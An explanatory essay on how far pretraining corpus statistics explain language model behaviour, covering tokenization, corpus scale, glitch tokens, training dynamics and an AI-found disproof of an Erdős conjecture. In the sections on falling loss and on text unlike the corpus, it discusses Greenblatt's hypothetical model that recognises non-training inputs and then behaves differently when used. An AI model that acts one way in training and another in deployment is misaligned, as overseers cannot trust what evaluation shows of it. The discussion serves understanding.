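# Do training data statistics explain what language models do? The claim, the evidence, and how to investigate pretraining corpora

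## What language models are trained on, and what it means to explain their behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers choose a design with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but they don't write the rules by which the model answers. An automatic procedure sets the parameters so that the model predicts a very large collection of text as well as it can. Models built this way translate, write software and prove theorems. They also make odd mistakes and show odd habits, and often nobody can explain in detail why.

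One proposal is that many of these behaviours would look straightforward if we examined the training text closely enough. To judge that proposal, we need to know something about what the text is and how training uses it, and to decide what would count as an explanation.

### Tokens and the corpus

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software draws up the list of allowed tokens before training starts. *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), describes the usual method. The list starts with every individual character. The software finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds it to the list as a new unit, and repeats this until the list reaches its planned size. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. Pair frequencies in the sample therefore affect the model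 through its token list. Words from a language with little text in the sample are split into long strings of short pieces, which affects how well the model handles that language.

The corpus is the text that developers train the model on. Most of it usually comes from web crawls, which are copies of public web pages collected by automatic programs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose main corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, is about 76% web crawl, 14% academic papers and other PDFs, and 7% program code. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 datasets for Marin, an open model-building project. A handful of them supply most of the tokens. The smaller ones include books, mathematics problems with solutions, records of AI agents at work, and illustrations stored as code.

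A growing part of the training text is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. NVIDIA released an English web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for a late stage of Olmo 3's training, and more than half of them are labelled synthetic. Some of this text consists of Reddit threads that a commercial model rewrote as multiple-choice questions. Researchers looking for the source of a model's skill at exams therefore need to examine synthetic text as well as ordinary web pages.

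Developers also decide how often each document appears. To illustrate their method, Ettinger and colleagues drop the lowest-scoring 40% of web text and repeat the top 5% seven times. Held's team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how heavily to draw on each of 200 groups of documents, sorted by topic and quality. The word "corpus" can therefore mean the pool of collected documents or the mix used in training, and the mix is the one that matters for questions about behaviour. A phrase from a favoured page may count seven times as much in the mix as in the pool.

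Open corpora now run to tens of trillions of tokens. Marin's collection held 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents before cleaning, and Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled from uncopyrighted or openly licensed text, has about two trillion. According to Held, recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Corpora were far smaller a few years ago. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted 7.8 billion tokens in OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

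The table shows how long a person would need to read all this at 238 words a minute, the silent reading speed for English non-fiction that Brysbaert (2019) estimated by pooling 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?*. It assumes that four tokens make about three words, a common rule of thumb for English, and that the person reads without stopping.

| Corpus | Tokens | Reading time without a break | Token count from |
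|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 7.8 billion | 47 years | Elazar and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 12,000 years | Langlais and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 6 trillion | 36,000 years | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Marin's collection, before cleaning | 25.25 trillion | 150,000 years | Held |
| Multilingual collection | 30 trillion | 180,000 years | Oepen and colleagues |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because code and mathematics take longer to read than prose and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A determined person could have read OpenWebText in a lifetime, but its successors are too large for anyone to read, so every statement about what a modern corpus contains relies on a sample, a counting program, or a search index.

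### From corpus to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The procedure takes a stretch of the corpus, has the model give a probability to every possible next token at each position, and compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

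L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors add a lot to the loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots this loss for a model that finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. Each step used 46.1 million tokens, so the model was adjusted roughly 390,000 times.

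The formula has no term for truth, grammar or arithmetic, but a model may still learn them because they help with prediction. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence that stops just before the year the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. Many years would read fluently there, but only a model whose parameters somehow encode the fact will reliably give 1776 a high probability.

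Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not dependably behave as an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training as everything developers do to the model after that first pass over the corpus. For Olmo 3, it had three parts: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days for the largest Olmo 3 model, and post-training took about nine. Developing an assistant can involve many models. Feuer's map of how one Marin assistant was developed has 14 models, with 15 connections between them.

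The two stages are also not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning late in Olmo 3's base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. An assistant-like habit in an Olmo 3 base model therefore may not have come from ordinary web pages.

Connecting a model's behaviour to its training data requires access to that data, and preferably to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of models with an experimental design trained on Dolma 3 Mix, includes 386 checkpoints and the order in which training used the documents, so researchers can recover the text behind any step. A fully open model is one released with its training data, and usually with its code and checkpoints. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a Swiss family of such models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ask for more than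 this, including open weights and recipes as well as data and code, and published values to guide the model's conduct. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another recent fully open model, released with checkpoints from every major stage of training.

Such releases are the exception. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 27 open-weight releases and found that none adequately documented which domains its pretraining text came from. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models are less capable than open-weight ones, and Feuer puts Marin's assistant nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. The models that outsiders can study most thoroughly are therefore weaker than the ones whose behaviour puzzles people most, so researchers who apply findings from the weaker models to the stronger ones need to argue that those findings carry over.

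### Training data statistics

A training data statistic is any quantity that one can compute from the corpus alone, without running the model. Elazar and colleagues built a toolkit on two operations, counting and searching, and got sixteen kinds of analysis out of it, from the lengths of documents to the presence of test questions in the training text. An invented corpus of three sentences is enough to show the statistics that matter most here:

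- Ann picked a number and the number was seven.
- Ben picked a number and the number was four.
- The lucky number was seven.

If we treat each word as one token and ignore capitals and full stops, the count of "number" is 5 and the count of "seven" is 2. A co-occurrence count is the number of times two tokens appear in the same unit of text. Here the unit is the sentence, and "picked" and "seven" co-occur once. A token's next-token share is the fraction of a context's occurrences in which that token comes next. "Number was" occurs three times, followed twice by "seven" and once by "four", so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. These shares form the empirical next-token distribution for that context.

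A model that sees only the last two words minimises its average loss by matching these shares. If it gives "seven" a probability of 2/3 and "four" 1/3, its average loss over the three occurrences is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.84 for a 90 to 10 split in favour of "seven". Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the shares in the corpus.

The shares depend on the context one picks. After "and the number was", they are one half each. After "Ann picked a number and the number was", the share of "seven" is 1, based on a single occurrence. Real models work with thousands of preceding tokens, and a prompt of that length will seldom have an exact match in the corpus. Anyone forecasting the answer from counts must therefore decide which shorter or similar contexts are relevant, and the counts do not determine which ones are.

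### What would count as an explanation

Suppose an assistant is repeatedly asked to pick a number from one to ten, and it answers "seven" 90% of the time. Any of the ten numbers would be a valid answer, and nobody intended the assistant to have a favourite. Someone who asks "Why seven?" may want a forecast, a cause or a mechanism.

A predictive explanation lets someone say in advance what the model will do. An investigator might count which numbers follow phrases like "pick a number from one to ten" in the corpus, find that seven is by far the most common, and predict before running the model that it will favour seven too. One correct prediction is weak evidence, since anyone who knows that people tend to pick seven could have guessed it. The evidence is stronger if the same counting rule also works for other ranges and other languages, or for a second model trained on a different corpus.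 The rule should also predict how often the model gives an answer. If seven follows in 30% of the passages but the model gives it 90% of the time, the count correctly predicts the most common answer but greatly underestimates how often the model gives it.

To explain a behaviour causally, the investigator must say what change in the data would alter it, and counts alone cannot show this. People's fondness for seven presumably shows up in web text, but it may also show up in the demonstrations and preferences used in post-training, and either could be responsible. To test the web text, the investigator has to replace "seven" with "four" in every passage that shows this fondness, retrain the model, repeat the same post-training, and ask the question again. If the answer is still seven, the passages predicted the behaviour but weren't necessary for it. Ettinger and colleagues put one full-scale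 run of their largest model at 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million, so investigators often have to use a smaller model or restart from a checkpoint instead. A much cheaper check is to ask the base model the same question. If it answers "seven" three times in ten, post-training produced the rise to nine in ten, but this doesn't show how much the web pages contributed to the base model's rate.

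Research on training data includes both predictive and causal work. Elazar and colleagues cite a strong correlation between how often a term occurs in the corpus and how well a model reasons with it, which is predictive evidence. They also cite a simulator of training runs, built to answer the causal question of what a model would have learned under a different training procedure. The simulator's answers are only as accurate as its imitation of real training.

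A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal computation that produces the answer. Here the investigator would look for the parts of the network whose activity makes it more likely to produce "seven" than other numbers, then alter those parts and check that the preference disappears. This does not require examining the corpus, so it could show exactly how the network arrives at "seven" without showing why training made it do so. Likewise, the retraining experiment could succeed without revealing anything about how the network works internally.

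Serrano and colleagues title one section of their guide "Knowing the model means knowing its training data". They add in a footnote that they do not consider models mere mimics, and that how far models copy and how far they generalise is still unresolved. Much of the disagreement over training data is about this open question. It concerns which behaviours that now seem mysterious could be explained by examining the training data, and whether the explanation would be predictive, causal or mechanistic. The answer can differ across these three senses even for a single behaviour. For example, the preference for seven might be easy to predict from counts in the data but get most of its strength from post-training, while its mechanism inside the network remains unexplained.

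## The view that the training data explain the behaviour

People who hold this view usually begin with how to predict a model's output. In March 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Cleo Nardo argued on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, that anyone who wants to predict, explain or control GPT-4's output should study the world rather than transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network that GPT-4 and most other language models use.

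Nardo's example is a scene from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* in which Caesar's wife, after a bad dream, begs him not to go to the Senate. In the play he goes, and the conspirators kill him. Nardo rewrites Caesar's last line so that he stays at home, and asks how GPT-4 would continue the text. Someone who knows Shakespeare's tragedies and the politics of the late Roman Republic can make an informed guess about whether Caesar escapes, but knowing how a transformer works doesn't help.

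### The argument from falling loss

Nardo argues that a network's output depends on its training data, architecture and training algorithm, but that, as a rule of thumb, knowing about the data is far more useful for any particular prompt. Nardo compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. A strong chess player can anticipate its moves better than someone who knows only its search algorithm. Similarly, an organic chemist is the best person to ask why GPT-4 got an organic chemistry question wrong.

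Nardo expects this advantage to grow as models improve, because of what happens when the cross-entropy loss falls. Let p be the distribution that generated the text and q the model's distribution. The average loss on text drawn from p is then

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the real uncertainty about what comes next, which no model can reduce. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Lowering the loss therefore brings q closer to p. If q ever reached p, models with entirely different designs would give the same probabilities, and we could forecast them from p alone.

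The last step in Nardo's argument is that GPT-4 was trained on almost everything, so knowing its data amounts to knowing about everything people write about. In practice, that means asking an expert on the topic of the prompt. Nardo concedes that it is more useful to study transformers for questions about all prompts at once, such as which regularities a transformer can learn. Nardo also expected the advice about experts to hold only from roughly GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5.

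Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, formally defines the limit as an ideal model called LLM-∞. It predicts the next token using every computer program that could have produced the internet's text, with more weight on shorter programs. No computer could run LLM-∞, but Nardo uses it as a first approximation of real models.

LLM-∞ needs its preference for short programs to handle prompts that its finite corpus doesn't contain. The rewritten Caesar scene is such a prompt. No one can look up what usually follows it, because it didn't exist until Nardo wrote it.

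The process that p describes is people writing about a world, whereas a training data statistic describes only the text they happened to produce. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described what a good predictor has to understand: "What is it about the world that creates this set of statistics?" Someone can agree with Sutskever and still doubt that counting tokens will explain much. Consulting experts such as Nardo's historian, who never opens the corpus, is a different research programme from searching the corpus, and the two can give different answers.

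Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Nardo's post, found a gap in the limit argument. Suppose a model estimates the probability that its input comes from pretraining. When the estimate falls below one in 100,000, the model puts 99% of its probability on the rare token "Xf", and otherwise it predicts normally. If it does this by mistake on one training token in 100,000, the correct token there keeps only 1% of its usual probability. This adds 4.6 to the loss at that position but only about 0.00005 to the average. Nobody would notice that increase, yet the model might write "Xf" constantly when people used it. Greenblatt did not think the point mattered much for the models of the time, but it shows that a low loss constrains a model only on text that resembles its training text. Greenblatt also objected that GPT-4 had gone through post-training, and guessed that the data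 from that stage would often be more informative than the pretraining corpus.

Another weakness is that the view makes it easy to explain behaviour after the fact. Nardo, in *All of Cleo Nardo's Comments + Replies*, isn't surprised when a base model refuses harmful requests, because a refusal is a reasonable prediction of what an assistant would do. A reader replied that this continuation wasn't obvious, and that explicit refusals may be more common on the internet than in real life. Both explanations appeal to the training data and sound plausible. To choose between them, someone would have to count refusals in the corpus and check who is refusing what.

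### What people noticed when they read the corpus

Another reader of Nardo's post worried about how long it would take to read the training data. A hundred hours would be enough to learn how transformers work, or to read roughly a million tokens, which is 0.0002% of GPT-3's training set. The reader guessed that learning about transformers would be a better use of the time.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has published a great deal about GPT-3, disagreed, and thought that reading a few hundred thousand tokens of training data would teach a person quite a lot, probably more than studying transformers would. Much of that reading would be from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

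Gwern gave several examples of puzzles that go away on reading:

- GPT-3 sometimes repeats a paragraph, or gives a scrap of vague text a paragraph to itself. Common Crawl's text files have the same faults, because the software that turns web pages into plain text duplicates some passages and drops the images that others depended on.
- Models of that period rarely worked through a problem step by step unless a user prompted them to. Most answers on the internet don't show their working either, and the ones that do tend to follow text that looks quite unlike a typical prompt.
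- GPT-3 is oddly uneven at poetry and puns. Gwern traced this to the way software splits text into tokens, which hides spelling and sound from the model, and not to the transformer.

Gwern added that they could have swapped most of what they knew about transformers for facts about other kinds of network without making anything they had written about GPT-3 much worse.

Greenblatt had read a very large amount of OpenWebText while studying the internal workings of small models, and gave an example of a mistake that such reading prevents. Only the larger versions of GPT-2 can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". A small model has room for only so many facts, and sports facts, such as which team Tom Brady plays quarterback for, lower the loss on OpenWebText much more than the Eiffel Tower's location does. A researcher who hadn't read the corpus might wrongly conclude that a model has to be as large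 as those versions before it can store facts.

These are the impressions of experienced readers, and neither Gwern nor Greenblatt backed them with counts or retrained models. But each impression can be tested. For instance, if Greenblatt is right, a small model trained on a corpus full of travel writing should learn where the Eiffel Tower is before it learns about quarterbacks.

A random sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate the share with some common feature to within about three percentage points, however large the corpus is, so being able to read only a tiny fraction of it matters less than it seems to. Sampling fails for rare things, such as the fragment " practition" (with a space in front), which occurs only 13 times as a separate token in OpenWebText. This fragment is one of the strings that make GPT-2 misbehave, but someone who read a million tokens at random would have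 less than one chance in 500 of finding it.

### Glitch tokens

Strings like these are called glitch tokens. They are entries in a model's token list that hardly ever appeared in its training data, and they provide the clearest example so far of strange behaviour that the training data explain.

A string can be in a model's token list but rare in its training data, because the list is often built from a smaller, different sample of text. The best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is the name of a Reddit user, and GPT-2's list also includes another username, " TheNitromeFan". If people post often on a forum where users count upwards together, their usernames can appear in the sample often enough for each to become a token. If the training corpus leaves out most of that forum, those tokens stay in the list but almost never appear in training.

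Fragments also arise because the software keeps the short tokens that it joins into longer ones. For example, it made " practition" as a step towards making " practitioner". Nearly every occurrence of the word now uses the longer token, so the fragment appears only in oddities such as "practitioneer" and "practitioning".

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains what happens inside the network to a token that never appears in the training text. A model represents each token as a row of numbers, and some models keep separate tables of these rows for input and output. In those models, training adjusts a token's input row only when the token appears in the text. An unused token's input row therefore keeps its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, and gives the network almost no information. In the output table, every training step makes the tokens that did not come next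 less likely. This pushes the rows for unused tokens in the same direction, and the model learns to almost never produce them.

GPT-4 misread the string " davidjl" when Willison (2023) tried it. The string probably comes from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in the counting forum. Land and Bartolo tested systematically for tokens that cause this problem. They used repetitive prompts that lead a model to give any ordinary token a high probability, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's list of tokens.

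Their results include something close to a natural experiment, because several developers reused a token list that others had built for different text. The table compares six models, each of which uses one of two lists.

| Model | Token list | Match between the list's sample and the model's corpus | Confirmed tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | close | 67 of 999 |
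| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | looser | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | looser | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | same dataset | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | same dataset | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | different dataset | 178 of 993 |

Models have more glitch tokens when their training corpus differs from the text used to build the token list. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, though these models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the corpus. For OLMo, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token appeared in training. Their measurements of the network tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude, so the relationship holds for ordinary tokens as well as glitch tokens.

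An independent investigator later searched OpenWebText for each token on a published list of GPT-2's glitch tokens, and prompted GPT-2 to see what text it associated with each one. This located the source of almost every token and left only two without a known source, both made of question marks and hyphens. One of the traced tokens is a run of 64 garbled characters, and all 9,468 of its occurrences come from archive.org, including a page where the garble continues for 200,000 characters. Others came from a nature charity's website and from software logs.

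The investigator also found useful hints in the token list alone. The software numbers tokens in the order it creates them. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever occurred without the longer one.

For glitch tokens, one account covers prediction, cause and mechanism reasonably well. Low counts predict which tokens will cause trouble, changing the corpus changes which tokens those are, and the undertrained rows show where in the network the trouble starts. This work is a good precedent for Izzo's 2026 call for "data-centric mechanistic interpretability". But the account also relies on knowing how training updates the network's two tables. Expertise about the world would not have supplied that knowledge, and no expert could have foreseen " practition". The counts also don't predict which wrong word a model will produce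 when given a glitch token. The case is unusually simple too, since it involves one token and one count, while most puzzling behaviours have no single string to search for.

### Swapping corpora and model recipes

Experiments have also tested how much the data matter for a model's overall ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public model recipe and a public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different pairings of recipe and corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, the method of adjusting the parameters, and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora run from OpenWebText to collections of web pages that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly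 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At the largest budget tested, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, six years of better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12.0-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better recipes. A formula that adds an effect for the corpus to an effect for the recipe accounts for 88% of the variance in scores, so a better corpus helps an old recipe about as much as a new one.

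By the usual rule of thumb, that budget is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on six billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Patel and Han warn that the advantage of good data may shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn poor text as well as good text. They also think the figure for recipes understates what model research achieved, since much of that research went into making very large training runs possible.

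The experiment is good causal evidence that data matter, because Patel and Han changed the corpus and the scores changed. It supports Nardo's rule of thumb only indirectly, because the figures 12.0 and 3.7 measure how much public corpora and public recipes improved over six years, not how much of a model's behaviour comes from each. If everyone had kept using OpenWebText, the figure for data would have been 1, but GPT-2's answers would have depended on its corpus just as much as they do now.

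The scores are also averages over thousands of questions, and the corpora differ in size, sources and filtering all at once. Someone could use these results to choose the best corpus without reading any of it, and the classifiers that select web pages work in much the same way. To explain why a model gets one question wrong, an investigator would still have to find the relevant passages and show that changing them changes the answer.

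## The view that the data are not enough

Most people who doubt the data view accept that the corpus matters a great deal. They object that someone could know everything in it and still be unable to say what a model trained on it will do, or why. They have four main arguments, each with a serious reply.

### Text unlike the corpus

Many different models could do almost equally well on the text in the corpus and behave differently elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt's imaginary model, which writes "Xf" whenever it rates its input as very unlikely to be training text, shows how cheap such differences can be. If it mistakenly moves a share s of its probability to "Xf" on a fraction ε of training tokens, the average loss rises by

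ΔL = −ε ln(1 − s)

Greenblatt's figures, ε = 0.00001 and s = 0.99, give an increase of about 0.00005. A model that is better at recognising training text makes fewer mistakes, so the increase is smaller. At one mistake in ten million tokens, it is about 0.0000005, even though the model behaves as strangely as before on unfamiliar text. Greenblatt therefore thought the problem might become important.

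So Nardo's argument from falling loss can't, on its own, support forecasts about text that the model can tell apart from its corpus. But Greenblatt's calculation doesn't show that training would produce this model. The loss doesn't reward writing "Xf", and training corrects individual mistakes even when they hardly change the average. Each step of the Marin run that Dial describes used 46.1 million tokens, so about 460 tokens per step would push the model to stop if it made one mistake in 100,000, but only about five would if it made one in ten million.

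Experiments suggest that training leaves real models some of this freedom. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe work on random seeds, the numbers software uses to generate a model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training. Near the point where a new ability appears, models trained with different seeds can form clusters that generalise in different ways. They also cite models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models did well on the usual test but relied on shortcuts that failed on specially designed sentences. For example, a model that looks only for shared words will wrongly conclude from "The judge was paid by the actor" that the judge paid the actor.

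Defenders of the data view can reply that training favours simple solutions, so someone who knows the regularities in the corpus can usually extend them to new text. Nardo built this preference into the ideal model LLM-∞. The reply is reasonable, but the preference for simplicity comes from the network and the training procedure, so nobody can find it by studying the corpus. It also does not always favour the rule people had in mind, since looking for shared words is simpler than working out who paid whom.

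### Explaining more than one answer

In the discussion under Nardo's post, one person wrote that the best explanation for why a chatbot answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is that Paris is the capital of France. Another found this unsatisfying because it doesn't help answer other questions about the same model, such as which capitals it gets wrong and why, whether it can identify which cities are near each other, and what it answers for a country that has moved its capital.

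The fact about Paris predicts the model's answer only if we assume that the model is right. On that assumption, we would also predict that it knows every other capital, and we would learn nothing about its errors. An answer can also be right for an unexpected reason. The objector mentioned Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of its questioners. The correct sums would have predicted Hans's answers poorly when nobody present knew the right answer.

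This objection weakens Nardo's advice to consult experts on the world more than it weakens the idea of counting things in the corpus. An investigator could count how often each country appears with its capital and with its other cities. From these counts, the investigator might predict that the model will be reliable on France and unreliable on countries that the web rarely mentions. They might also predict that it will sometimes answer "Sydney" for Australia, or "Lagos" for Nigeria, which moved its capital to Abuja in 1991. If the errors turned out as predicted, one rule would explain the answers for nearly 200 countries.

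Even so, the rule would need facts from outside the corpus. Greenblatt's example of GPT-2 and the Eiffel Tower suggests that the number of mentions a model needs depends on its size. We also can't tell from the counts whether a model that can name a capital will use that fact when it plans a train journey. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, makes a similar point about searching the corpus for phrases from a model's output. The search may find pieces of a translation or a poem, but the matches don't explain how the model combined them.

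Counts can also correctly predict the direction of a model's bias but not its size. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in official labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues report that matching this rate in the training images isn't enough, and that no current training method achieves the target. They cite one study in which image classifiers exaggerated a bias in the data mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model was supposed to learn. The same proportion in the data can therefore lead to different proportions in the output, depending on how hard the group and the category are to recognise.

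### The route through training

Counting what a corpus contains ignores the order in which a model is trained on it, and order matters because what the model has already learned affects what it learns next. In their position paper, published in June 2026, Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to study this learning process. They complain that developers usually wait until a finished model produces bad results and then patch it. For instance, when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

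Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by three increasingly difficult abilities. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to notice that a run is going wrong and redirect it, and the third is to design training so that it reliably produces the desired properties. Developers can already predict the loss fairly well from a model's size and computing budget, but they can rarely predict biases or safety-relevant behaviour. Biderman and colleagues add that none of these abilities is sufficient for understanding. For example, someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

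Memorisation is one of this view's best examples of why timing matters. Researchers hypothesised that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods found one. Even repetition and recency together don't fully determine what a model memorises. Models memorise text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. Two passages that appear equally often in the training data may therefore have different chances of being memorised.

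Researchers can test the effect of timing more directly by restarting training several times from the same checkpoint, changing one thing, and comparing the resulting models. Barez and colleagues describe such experiments, along with a related finding that degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits in the networks, while the same degradation later did not. A description of the corpus that leaves out the order of the data couldn't distinguish these two cases.

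The history of a training run can also correct a mistaken explanation of the finished model. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the position paper, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Image-recognition networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing units that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. Someone who studied only the finished network might assume it needed those units. Saphra compares them to vestigial features in animals.

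Defenders of the data view can reasonably reply that much of the course of training seems to depend on the corpus too. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes experiments that compare a model's predictions during training with those of simple n-gram models. The model's predictions look most like plain word frequencies early on, then like predictions from pairs of words, and later like predictions from sequences of three, four and five words. Barez and colleagues cite a study that followed one million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and differed less from run to run on those tokens.

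Different training runs may also produce similar models. Trott reports on models trained on the same data in the same order but with different starting parameters. Their predictions quickly became alike, then drifted apart, and then slowly came together again. This last stage was clearest in the larger models. Trott speculates that they were converging on the same account of language, which is what Nardo's argument about falling loss would lead us to expect. However, all these models are far smaller than current assistants, and none of the runs changed the order of the data. Models could also agree on most text and still differ on rare inputs, which is where Greenblatt's argument applies.

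Studies of training share a weakness with the data view, since both make it easy to explain things after the fact. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective. Researchers find the relevant mechanism in the finished model, then look for signs of it in older checkpoints. Very few have publicly predicted what a training run would produce.

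### Results that no corpus contained

Models now solve problems that nobody had solved when their training text was written. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns a problem he posed in 1946, which is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form eight such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

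Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

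The disproof was not in the training data, and the existing literature would have led a reader to expect the unit distance conjecture to be true. Erdős repeatedly said he believed it, and most experts agreed. Timothy Gowers, one of nine mathematicians who discuss the proof in the companion paper *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it. This case counts against Nardo's advice to predict a model's output by asking an expert on the topic, because most experts would have bet against a disproof.

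Whether the methods were in the data is a separate question. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. After rescaling, two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called number fields, that contain many more numbers with absolute value 1. It treated part of each system as a grid in many dimensions and projected that grid onto the plane. Alon and colleagues traced which of these ideas mathematicians already had.

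| Ingredient of the proof | In the earlier literature? |
|---|---|
| Looking for counterexamples in number fields | To some extent |
| Counting numbers of absolute value 1 in one fixed number field | Yes |
| Using small primes to produce such numbers | A similar strategy, for another purpose |
| Infinite sequences of number fields with the required properties | Yes, with uses in coding theory and sphere packing |
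| Letting the number field grow without limit in this problem | No |

OpenAI likewise describes the number theory as well known to specialists and its use in plane geometry as a great surprise. The model's reason for trying number theory also had a precedent. An edited record of its reasoning connects extreme arrangements of points with algebra and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians, had already remarked on the close links between such problems and number theory.

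Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. In principle, the choice between proving and disproving is one bit of information, but the hint tells more to someone who expects the conjecture to be true. An expert who gives a counterexample a 5% chance would gain −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits. A later hint would be to try a sequence of growing number fields. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, because many of the ideas had already been published and an expert would know them or could look them up.

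Some evidence suggests that a different model could also reach the same methods. *Stellar Colosseum*, a system that coordinates many AI agents, ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, according to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026). The researchers chose the conjecture as a test already knowing it was false, but the result supports the idea that the route to a disproof could be found from existing text.

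Defenders of the data view can therefore say that the model combined methods it had read about. But listing those methods afterwards is far from predicting that the model would combine them. The mathematical literature contains a huge number of techniques, and we can't tell from their presence which ones a model will combine, or on which problem. The model may also have learned to persist with a difficult argument during reinforcement learning, from its own answers, which were never in the pretraining corpus.

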